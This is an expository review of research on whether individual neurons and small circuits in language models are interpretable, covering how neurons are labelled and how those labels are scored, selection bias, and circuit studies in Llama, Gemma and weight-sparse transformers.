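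Some properties may need many neurons because they combine several simpler properties. Durrani and colleagues found that plural proper nouns relied on more neurons than interjections or the word "to" did, possibly because proper nouns are a very varied group. Similarly, a model might recognise living female footballers by combining one neuron for sport, one for gender and one for being alive. A probe limited to a single neuron would then do badly, even though each of the three neurons was readable.

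The effect of model size on how concentrated a property is depends on the property. In the sparse-probing study, programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, parts of speech and compound words changed little, and some simple properties became less concentrated. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python and people shouting online. This agrees with Cammarata's claim that neurons become narrower in larger models. Larger size can't be the whole explanation for the medium GPT-2's smaller share of universal neurons, because the small Pythia model had the same low share.

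The effects of architecture are hard to separate from those of training. Durrani and colleagues compared BERT and XLNet, which have the same number and size of layers. XLNet's coordinates were more often specific to one property than BERT's, which were more often shared between properties. This may be because the two models learn from different prediction tasks.

The role of a narrow training corpus is also uncertain. The sentiment neuron came from a network that had read only reviews, and Karpathy's cells came from networks trained on one novel or one body of code. But Pythia, which was trained on broad data, also has neurons for French and Go, so a narrow corpus isn't necessary. A direct test would be to train the same network once on reviews and once on general text, then look for a sentiment neuron in both.

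### How selection shapes the record

A search over enough neurons will find one that seems to detect a property, even if the model doesn't represent that property. Suppose a researcher looks for a neuron in Gemma 3 4B that detects such a property, using 100 labelled texts, half with the property and half without. If each of the model's 348,160 neurons classified the texts by independent coin tosses, the best one would still get about 73 right. On 100 new texts, the same neuron would get about 50 right.

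Testing on new texts solves this problem, and Gurnee and colleagues tested their sparse probes this way. But it doesn't correct for unpublished failed searches. If researchers look for 100 properties and write about only the five with clean neurons, all five findings may be correct, but readers will still overestimate how common such neurons are.

A comparison with random neurons doesn't solve this either. Gao and colleagues' neurons clearly beat random ones, but the next 35 on the list might too. Checking this would require removing the selected neurons, repeating the search and measuring how well the replacements do. Cavus and colleagues suggest a related test for future work, intervening on neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones.

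Studies that start from a fixed list of properties, or from every neuron in a model, are better evidence of how common these neurons are. The sparse-probing study reports the failure with compound words as well as the success with French. The GPT-2 comparison gives the share of all neurons that recur in other training runs, not the share that are readable.

Selection can also hide readable neurons. A probe can find a neuron only for a property that someone has labelled, and nobody had a label for "makes the model less confident without changing its answer". Gurnee and colleagues' automated tests left many readable universal neurons unclassified, because topics are harder to label than words or grammar. The published examples therefore probably exaggerate how clean a typical neuron is and miss some properties that have their own neurons.

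## Whether a label captures what a unit does

The three views differ on how many units are readable partly because their standards differ. Someone writes a short label for a unit, such as "French text", and counts the unit as readable if the label seems good enough. Depending on how strict the standard is, anywhere from most neurons to hardly any may pass in the same model.

### Labels from the strongest examples

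To label a unit, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and pick out the ten or twenty passages where the unit's activation is highest. A person or a language model then looks for something the passages have in common. Starting with the strongest activations is sensible because they tend to affect the output most, but the sample is tiny. A unit that is active on 1% of tokens is active 100,000 times in 10 million tokens, so twenty examples cover one activation in 5,000.

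A feature's weaker activations can look quite different from its strongest ones. One learned feature in the dictionary for Anthropic's 512-neuron model seemed to stand for God. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, closer study showed that such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to text with no logical connection to God.

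Strong examples also don't show how broad a label should be. Suppose all twenty passages contain "don't stop". The labels "stop", "stop after a negation" and "encouragement" fit them equally well. To choose between the labels, a researcher needs near misses such as "the bus stop", which are rare among the strongest examples.

Labels based on the texts that activate a unit also leave out what the unit does to the output. Llama's "John" neuron helps the model produce that name when the answer is a password cracker or a Gospel author, but Shone and Dunlap point out that the neuron's automatically written label doesn't mention John. Researchers can instead describe a neuron by the tokens whose scores it raises most. Finding those tokens takes a single matrix multiplication, but they reveal less about neurons that mainly influence later layers.

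### The interpretability illusion

More surprisingly, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that the pattern a neuron seems to respond to can depend on which texts are searched. BERT is a language model from Google that learns by filling in missing words. Bolukbasi and colleagues gathered the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron from several collections of text, including Wikipedia and books. The top sentences from one collection often had an obvious pattern, but those from another could have a different pattern that was just as obvious. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons.

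"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that any collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. To see how a narrow slice can mislead, suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of 3 if a sentence is about sport, 3 if it is a question, and 1 if it contains a number. In an encyclopedia with almost no questions, the top sentences are sports results. In a collection of customers' questions about software, every sentence is a question and none is about sport, so the top sentences are those containing numbers. A researcher using the encyclopedia would label the neuron "sports results", one using the customers' questions would label it "version numbers", and neither would notice that it responds to questions.

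Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several collections. Their result shows that a convincing pattern in the top examples is weak evidence for a label, even when every example fits. It doesn't rule out a good description of these neurons, because someone might still find one that covers all the patterns, as Cammarata thinks he did for the cat-and-car neuron.

### Predicting activations from the label

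*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (OpenAI, 2023) scored how well labels fit instead of relying on impressions. GPT-4 wrote each label, and a second model used it to predict the neuron's activation at every token of new passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Cunningham and colleagues scored their labels the same way. This method made it possible to test labels for every neuron in GPT-2 XL without a person reading them.

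The score depends heavily on which passages the second model gets. By default, OpenAI mixed passages that strongly activated the neuron with random ones. Labels for 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7 on this mixture, a score at which the predictions account for about half of the variation in the activations. Only 0.2% did so on random passages alone. Cammarata describes the well-known 1.7% as coming from "our most generous measure".

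The method can also reward labels that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI describes a label that makes the second model predict an activation for "stop" in every context. Suppose the unit responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the test passages contain 640 tokens and eight uses of "stop", five of them after "don't" or "won't", three of the eight predicted activations are wrong, but the correlation is still 0.79. In ordinary text, where perhaps one "stop" in ten follows those words, the same label would score only about 0.3.

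EleutherAI also uses an easier test called detection, in which a model reads whole passages and judges whether each one contains the feature. Detection takes much less compute, so researchers can check a label on many more passages, but it doesn't measure how strong the activation is or where it occurs.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard. Its observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all inputs that fit its label and on no others. Its causal test checks whether the neuron affects the model's behavior in the way the label implies. If a neuron represents the year mentioned in a sentence, copying its activation from a sentence about 1998 into one about 2003 should make the model behave as if it had read 1998.

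Huang and colleagues applied both tests to OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. Even the labels with the best scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect their labels implied. The causal result is harder to interpret than the observational one because other neurons may carry the same information.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A label can also be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two kinds of Pythia model that cannot predict text: copies saved before training began, and models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, keeping the average and spread of each weight matrix the same.

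For each dictionary, a language model wrote labels for 100 features. The researchers tested the labels with a task called fuzzing, in which they marked some tokens in a passage and asked a model whether the marks were in the right places for a given feature. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, where the trained network received a new list of random numbers for each occurrence of a token.

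The difference between the two controls suggests why random networks do so well. A network with random weights still receives the same list of numbers each time the word "bridge" appears, and its layers pass on a scrambled but fairly consistent version of that list. A dictionary can learn a feature that detects this pattern, and "the word *bridge*" is then a correct label for it. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features from the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

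The control undermines the common argument that a dictionary must have found what a model learned if its labels score well on average. It doesn't show that the labels are wrong, or that dictionaries for trained models contain only word detectors. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to photographs as well as text, and random weights would be very unlikely to connect the two. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks better in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer transformer.

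Heap and colleagues tested dictionaries, so their result doesn't carry over directly to the audits of neurons, but a similar comparison with an untrained model would be useful for those audits. If AI agents found one main job for half of the neurons in an untrained copy of Qwen, a figure of 90% for the trained model would be much less impressive.

### From 1.7% to 70% in the same model

OpenAI's 1.7% and Cammarata's more recent 70% both describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, which hasn't changed since 2023, so the difference comes entirely from how people studied them. The AI tools that write the labels have improved, but the standard has also changed. In 2023 a neuron passed if its label predicted its activations with a correlation above 0.7, whereas in 2026 it passed if it appeared to have one main meaning.

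A neuron can easily meet the newer standard and fail the older one. Suppose a neuron responds to ships, and the test passages contain 640 tokens, 60 of them in passages about ships. The second model uses the label "ships" to predict an activation on all 60, but the neuron is active on only 20 of them, mostly nouns. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.56, so the neuron fails the older standard, although most people would say it has one meaning.

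Conversely, a neuron with two meanings can pass the 2023 test. One that responds strongly to French and weakly to chess could pass if the passages that activated it most were all French and the random passages happened not to mention chess. A careful reader who looked at the weak activations would find both meanings.

OpenAI found that labels written by human contractors also scored poorly in absolute terms by the 2023 standard. Better labels alone are therefore less likely to explain the increase, but they still could, because the contractors couldn't run experiments on a neuron as today's agents can.

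Someone could separate the effects of better tools and a looser standard by using the 2023 method to score the new labels for Cammarata's sample of 500 neurons. At the old rate of 1.7%, eight or nine would pass. If 300 passed, better tools would account for most of the change, but if only 20 did, the looser standard would. The 90% for Qwen3-32B is even less comparable with the 1.7% because it counts poles in a different model.

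### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who thinks the newer standard is too loose, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK.

People can agree that a neuron responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" and still disagree about how many meanings it has. Someone who allows a main function with related offshoots will count one, while someone who wants a single description that covers all the triggers may count three. There has to be some limit on what a label can contain, or every neuron would count as having one meaning. "Cat faces, car fronts and cat legs" is a reasonably accurate label for the cat-and-car neuron, but that kind of list is why researchers called the neuron polysemantic.

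Two years before the essay, Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, proposed a stricter standard in a discussion of sparse autoencoders on the forum thread *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024). He wanted to judge learned features by whether people can give "necessary and sufficient explanations" for when they activate. This is close to Huang and colleagues' observational test. Many of Cammarata's neurons would probably fail Gao's standard unless their labels included the offshoots.

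Cammarata anticipates much of this in the essay, but he doesn't think much in interpretability depends on what counts as one thing. He would describe a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. He cares more about why those meanings share a neuron.

This is a good reply if the question is whether networks pack unrelated things together. It is less helpful to someone who wants to rely on a label, because a unit that also responds to something closely related can still cause a false alarm. Hindustan Times reports a similar worry from Nanda, who thinks researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they have understood all of it.

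Cammarata also argues against using the same cut-off for every neuron. Researchers often study the top few percent of a neuron's activations, but neurons differ in how often they have anything to respond to. Suppose one token in 10,000 is relevant to a neuron for the *Titanic*. Its top 1% would contain 99 other tokens for each relevant one, and the neuron would seem incoherent. For a neuron that responds to French, in a collection where 5% of the text is French, the top 1% could be entirely French. A cut-off at half of each neuron's maximum activation might suit both. But choosing cut-offs neuron by neuron gives researchers more freedom to pick one that makes a neuron look coherent.

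The description of the best-known example, the cat-and-car neuron, has already needed a correction. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. The revised description is more plausible, but it also means that "V shape" alone isn't a complete label.

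### Neurons as an Interpretable Basis

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared in November 2026. Tigges and colleagues study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and try to make the judgment that a neuron has "one meaning" depend less on a reader's impression. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation on a given text and which later neurons use the result. They then group activations with similar connections and call each group a mode. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way.

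They report that most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This answers Nanda better than another set of intuitive labels would, because it uses evidence from the network's own connections. But someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode.

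The results mainly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. For each token, they also kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the model had chosen and set the rest to zero. This raised the prediction error by just 2.9%. If weak activations matter so little, a label can reasonably ignore them.

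That may be less true of other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that these figures come from one model and repeats the measurement on 23 models. With the same 2.9% limit on the increase in error, the Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons on each token, compared with 7.8% in the original test. A label that covers only the strongest activations would therefore leave out more of what matters in Gemma 3.

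AI agents wrote the labels by running experiments on the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested the labels in several ways. In one test, a model predicted a neuron's activations from its label, and the researchers used the predictions in place of the real values. In the high-activation range, this repaired 73% of the damage caused by ablating the neuron, measured relative to a ceiling on how much the test could repair. If ablation did 10 units of damage and the ceiling was 8, for instance, the predictions would repair about 5.8. The test is demanding because the predictions have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use.

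In another test, a model used the labels to write new text, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A label that only happened to fit the top examples would be unlikely to lead to such text. But the test can't reveal triggers that the label leaves out, because the model writes text based on the label.

### What an accuracy of 95% means

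According to the paper's abstract, a model given a neuron's label can predict whether the neuron will be active somewhere in a passage "with 95% accuracy vs random text". The model doesn't have to find the right token, and the comparison is with random passages. People have repeated the 95%, the paper's best-known number, as the accuracy with which the labels predict when a neuron is active, which is a broader claim.

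Accuracy also means little without knowing how often the unit is active. For a neuron that is active on one token in a thousand, the label "never active" would be right 99.9% of the time. The table compares this label with a more useful one that is right on 95% of active tokens and 95% of inactive ones.

| | 100,000 ordinary tokens, 100 active | 2,000 selected tokens, 1,000 active |
|---|---|---|
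| Accuracy of "never active" | 99.9% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the useful label | 95% | 95% |
| Share of the useful label's positive predictions that are right | 1.9% | 95% |

On ordinary text, the useless label has the higher accuracy. The useful label correctly marks 95 of the 100 active tokens but also marks 4,995 inactive ones, so someone who used it to find the neuron's activations would nearly always be wrong. On the balanced set, the useful label does clearly better than the useless one.

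Judging whole passages instead of tokens helps only a little. If the neuron's activations were scattered at random, about 6% of 64-token passages would contain an activation, and always answering "no" would be right 94% of the time. The words "vs random text" suggest that Tigges and colleagues compared random passages with ones chosen because the neuron was active in them. In that case, 95% would be a much better result than on ordinary text. How much better depends on the proportion of each kind of passage, which the abstract doesn't give.

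Even a balanced test can be too easy if the negative examples are random. One neuron in the study responds to the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about wealth inequality. Suppose its label were just "economic inequality", and the test used 500 passages where the neuron is active and 500 random ones. If 2% of the random passages were about inequality, the loose label would be right 99% of the time. If the test instead used 500 negative examples about inequality that never mention "the 1%", the label's accuracy would fall to 50%.

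## How much of a model's behaviour runs through few units

A unit can have an accurate label and still make little difference to what the network does. To measure how much a behaviour depends on a few units, researchers look for its circuit, a small set of units and connections that together produce the behaviour. They then test the model with only the circuit working, and again with only the circuit removed.

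### Two scores for a circuit

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two standard scores. Both need a number m that measures the behaviour. If the behaviour is choosing the right verb after "The parents", m can be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". The researchers compute m for the intact model M, with only the circuit C working, with only C removed, and with all the candidate units removed (∅):

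faithfulness = (m(C alone) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Removing a unit here means replacing its activation with its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does everything the model does, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model does none of it. The name "completeness" is confusing, since a lower score means a more complete circuit.

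The sentiment neuron shows why both scores matter. If m is the accuracy that Donnelly and Roegiest measured on IMDB, and guessing gives 50%, the neuron has a faithfulness of 0.98 and a completeness of 0.99. The neuron alone does almost as well as the whole layer, but so does the rest of the layer without it. (As before, these figures concern a classifier's input, not the running network.)

### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

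Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on a benchmark of sentence beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences per template to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. A circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons (about 0.04%) was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

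Earlier researchers had needed far more neurons, and had concluded that circuits should consist of dictionary features instead. Arora and colleagues made two changes. First, they read the neurons' activations before the MLP layer multiplies them by its outgoing weights, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the layer's output, which are coordinates of the residual stream.

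The second change was a better attribution method, meaning a way to estimate every neuron's effect without removing each one separately. Such methods multiply the change in a neuron's activation between two sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", by a slope, which is how much m changes when the activation changes slightly:

attribution = Δa · ∂m/∂a

The slope isn't constant, so the usual method, Integrated Gradients, averages it over several points between the two activations, which is slow and can be inaccurate. The newer method, RelP, calculates the slope once, in a simplified copy of the model. The copy keeps the attention patterns, the rescaling of the residual stream and part of each neuron's gate fixed at their values for that sentence, so most of the remaining computation is linear. The researchers used the copy only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits in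 the original model.

With both changes, neurons did about as well as features from sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar. These results remove one of the main practical reasons for preferring sparse autoencoders, at least for this task. Neurons are also part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error.

The 200 neurons still don't produce the verb by themselves. The attention layers stay intact during the test, and the average activations of the removed neurons carry whatever the benchmark's sentences have in common, such as that a verb comes next. The measure m also compares only two forms of one verb. If a circuit lowered the scores of "are" and "is" equally and made the model predict an unrelated word, its faithfulness would stay the same. The experiment therefore shows that few neurons determine whether the model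 favours the singular or plural verb in these sentences.

A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, and these were much less sparse. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness above 80%. A person could read a list of 200 neurons but not a diagram with that many connections.

### From Dallas to Austin

Subject–verb agreement is a simple choice, so Arora and colleagues also studied the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which used features from transcoders, had shown these steps in a Claude model.

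In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found 257 neurons with a large enough effect on the answer. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched the ones in Anthropic's graphs.

Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named another state's capital. They also varied the activation of the most influential "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state.

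The match with Anthropic's groups is less striking than it looks, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons because of their labels. The six groups leave out the other 234 neurons that passed the threshold. The steering results are better evidence, since a neuron's label doesn't guarantee that changing the neuron's activation will have the expected effect. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

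### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The same model also answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. It does this instead of moving around a circle, even though it stores months and weekdays in circles.

They showed this by copying the relevant part of the residual stream from one prompt to another. When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit when it works with months. The copying produced one of these two kinds of answer in over 60% of cases. Even when the model got a question about months wrong, it had often calculated the right sum and failed only at converting it to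 a month.

The addition happens mostly in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues first located the directions in the residual stream that carry the sum, then looked for neurons whose outgoing weights point along them. They found 28 such neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. All the neurons they found for months and weekdays were among these 28, as were all but one of those for hours.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting all the layer's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%. Most of the errors in the second test involved two large numbers, so the researchers think they probably missed some neurons that matter for large sums.

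Each of these neurons responds to sums in a repeating pattern, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10 has about the same activation for sums of 4, 14 and 24, so it carries information about the last digit. The two neurons with period 2 distinguish odd from even sums. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, the model's predictions shifted towards neighbouring answers, which are odd when the correct sum is even and even when it is odd.

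Neurons with the same period each shift the residual stream in a slightly different direction, and their combined shift points to the right position on a circle for that period. No single neuron in the group represents the number 14. A few neurons produce the behaviour and each one's role can be described, but the result is still a pattern over several of them, so both Cammarata and the researchers who favour directions could cite this case.

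Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. They also didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February.

### Searching without choosing the behaviour first

Agreement and addition already had names, and both seemed likely to have compact circuits, so they are weak evidence of how much ordinary text a model handles with such circuits. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tried to find out by deriving groups of neurons from the data. Most of them work at Goodfire, which also took part in the addition study.

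They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, with some smaller collections added. For each prompt, they estimated how much each MLP neuron affected the model's top prediction ŷ at the last token:

attribution = | a · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂a |

They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, except in the last two layers, where the effects seemed spread over more neurons. As a check, they applied the same formula to arithmetic prompts. The top 40 neurons in layer 18 included between 61% and 93% of those Feucht and colleagues had found, depending on the task.

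Shilov and colleagues next connected neurons that were important on the same prompts more often than chance would predict. A raw count would be misleading, because two neurons that are each important on many prompts will often coincide by chance. Suppose each is important on 1% of ten million prompts, or 100,000. If they were unrelated, they would coincide on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. A count of 1,300 would therefore be more than nine standard deviations above chance. Shilov and colleagues required at least eight. They also required the two neurons to coincide at least five times, because a single coincidence between very rare neurons can be many standard deviations above chance.

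This gives a graph in which each neuron is a point and a line joins each unusually frequent pair. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of neurons with many strong links to each other. The researchers ran it at six levels of fineness, because some communities appeared at only one level, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They separated out 17 neurons, which they call "always on", because these were among the most important on over 20% of prompts.

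### Three causal tests

Neurons that appear together don't necessarily do anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. In each test they set some neurons to zero at the last token and compared the model's new probabilities q for the next token with the original probabilities p. The measure was the KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. A community can span several layers, and the tests apply to some or all of those layers.

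| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

Testing whether a layer is necessary for a prediction rules out trivial results. If the layer made no difference, keeping any group of its neurons would preserve the prediction, so every group would count as sufficient.

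To see how strict the thresholds are, suppose there are only two possible next tokens and the model gives the first a probability of 90%. With natural logarithms, the divergence reaches 0.7 if that probability falls to about 33%, and 0.2 if it falls to about 62%. A community can therefore count as sufficient even if the model becomes noticeably less certain without the other neurons.

### Six neurons after "an"

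One community of six neurons, in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without these neurons it is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the six on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They chose the prompts without checking whether the community seemed to be involved. The six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, four of which are always on.

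| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's original probability averaged 0.57, so removing the six neurons changed it by nearly three quarters. Removing six random neurons usually made almost no difference. Oddly, removing only the six did more damage than removing nearly everything in those layers. Perhaps some of the other neurons favour words that start with a consonant, and the six normally outweigh them. Some prompts barely depended on the community, mainly common expressions such as "to give you an example", where other cues presumably lead the model to predict the word.

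The researchers then tested how the six neurons work together, using 100 prompts on which the community had passed the tests. They removed all the other neurons in the six layers, apart from the always-on ones, and tried all 64 combinations of the six. The average divergence was 4.56 with none of the six present and 0.06 with all of them. With only the neuron in layer 14, it was 0.68, and adding the neuron in layer 5 lowered it to 0.07.

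Yet removing any single neuron from the full group, including the one in layer 14, made almost no difference, and the divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raised it to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A researcher who removed the six neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered, as could happen with neurons 2 and 3 of the invented French layer.

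Other communities have little redundancy. One community of seven neurons helps the model copy a name, such as a file name, from earlier in the text. Removing one particular neuron of the seven raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The effect of removing one neuron can therefore differ greatly between similarly small communities.

### What the 10.3% covers

Across the six settings, Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities that passed the tests. One community of 9 neurons selects "is" or "are" after "there", another of 32 helps close parentheses, and a third of 42 takes part in multiplication. A language model sorted the communities from one setting into types, though its labels may be too broad. The largest type, at 42% of these communities, completes common phrases such as "each other". The next largest, at almost 20%, suppresses particular words that the model would otherwise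 predict too often. Grammar accounts for only 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts they cover, because a few grammatical rules apply widely.

On 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. On 8.7%, a single community passed in four or more layers, and on 3.3%, in twelve or more. When only communities of up to 16 neurons were counted, at least one still passed in at least one layer on 6.7% of the prompts.

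Some of this could be luck, because each prompt has thousands of communities, and many combinations of layers, that might pass. To estimate how much, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the sizes of the communities and the layers they span. On a smaller collection of about 850,000 prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% and the real ones 9.9%. The real communities are clearly better, but random groups still pass surprisingly often, perhaps partly because a single powerful neuron can be enough to pass in one layer, whichever group it ends up in. The baseline applies to passing in at least one layer, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the 3.3% for twelve layers is luck.

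The 10.3% is not an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour runs through small groups. The method can miss a group because the prompts contain too few examples of what the group does, or because the attribution formula underestimates its neurons. Leiden also puts each neuron in only one community at each setting, although a neuron may take part in several behaviours. The method also looks only at the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may respond to the numbers at earlier tokens, and the method would not connect them with the neurons that produce the answer. More text of the same kind may not increase coverage much, however, since the smaller run reached nearly the same coverage.

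A community that passes in one layer accounts only for what that layer's MLP contributes to the prediction, within the tolerance of 0.2, so the 10.3% doesn't mean that these prompts are fully explained. The model's other 31 layers work as usual during the test, as do all the attention layers, the always-on neurons and everything at earlier tokens. Even the "an" community explains only why the next word starts with a vowel, not why it is "essential" rather than "important", which depends on the rest of the sentence.

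The results also show the difference between the two kinds of "few". Individual communities are small, often with fewer than ten neurons. At one setting, ten communities covered about 1.5% of prompts, but all the communities together covered only 5.7%, and more than 5,000 of them explained at least ten prompts each. The first ten therefore provided about a quarter of the total coverage, and each additional community added very little.

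### Transformers trained to have few connections

Researchers can train models that are forced to have small circuits, instead of looking for such circuits in ordinary models. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. A neuron in such a model has few connections, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

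Researchers at OpenAI wrote 20 simple tasks that require the model to choose between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else in the network was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for good performance.

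One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Nodes include neurons, parts of attention heads, and the points where these read from or write to the residual stream. In an early MLP layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction.

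Researchers can use a circuit this small to predict a model's mistakes before anyone has seen them. Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list in code with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the whole text, and compares the average with a threshold. If that description is right, a long enough list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The sparse model made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability did too, which suggests that they use a related method.

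Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. For a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team hasn't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

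Some of the sparse networks' inefficiency comes from hardware and training. Computer chips multiply dense matrices much more efficiently than sparse ones, and the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The inefficiency therefore doesn't establish that good performance requires tangled connections. The experiment shows that a network can perform simple tasks through small, readable circuits. For more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread over nodes that also did other things, and it remains unclear whether such circuits can perform harder tasks. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform some tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is the third view's main claim.

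Researchers have also tried to connect sparse and dense models by training one of each together, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Two cases aren't much evidence that the models work the same way.

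*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for the meaning of single weights. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers could be explained individually, but this was not true of a small dense Pythia model. Readable neurons in a dense model therefore don't guarantee readable connections, as the 100,000 arrows in the agreement circuit already suggested.

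### A small workspace of words

Researchers at Anthropic have found a different kind of concentration, in the residual stream. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they looked for the concepts that Claude models are ready to put into words, whether or not they do. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that most processing in the brain is unconscious, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace with limited room. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

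Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in each layer. They measured how a small change in the residual stream h at that layer affects the final residual stream at the same token and later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

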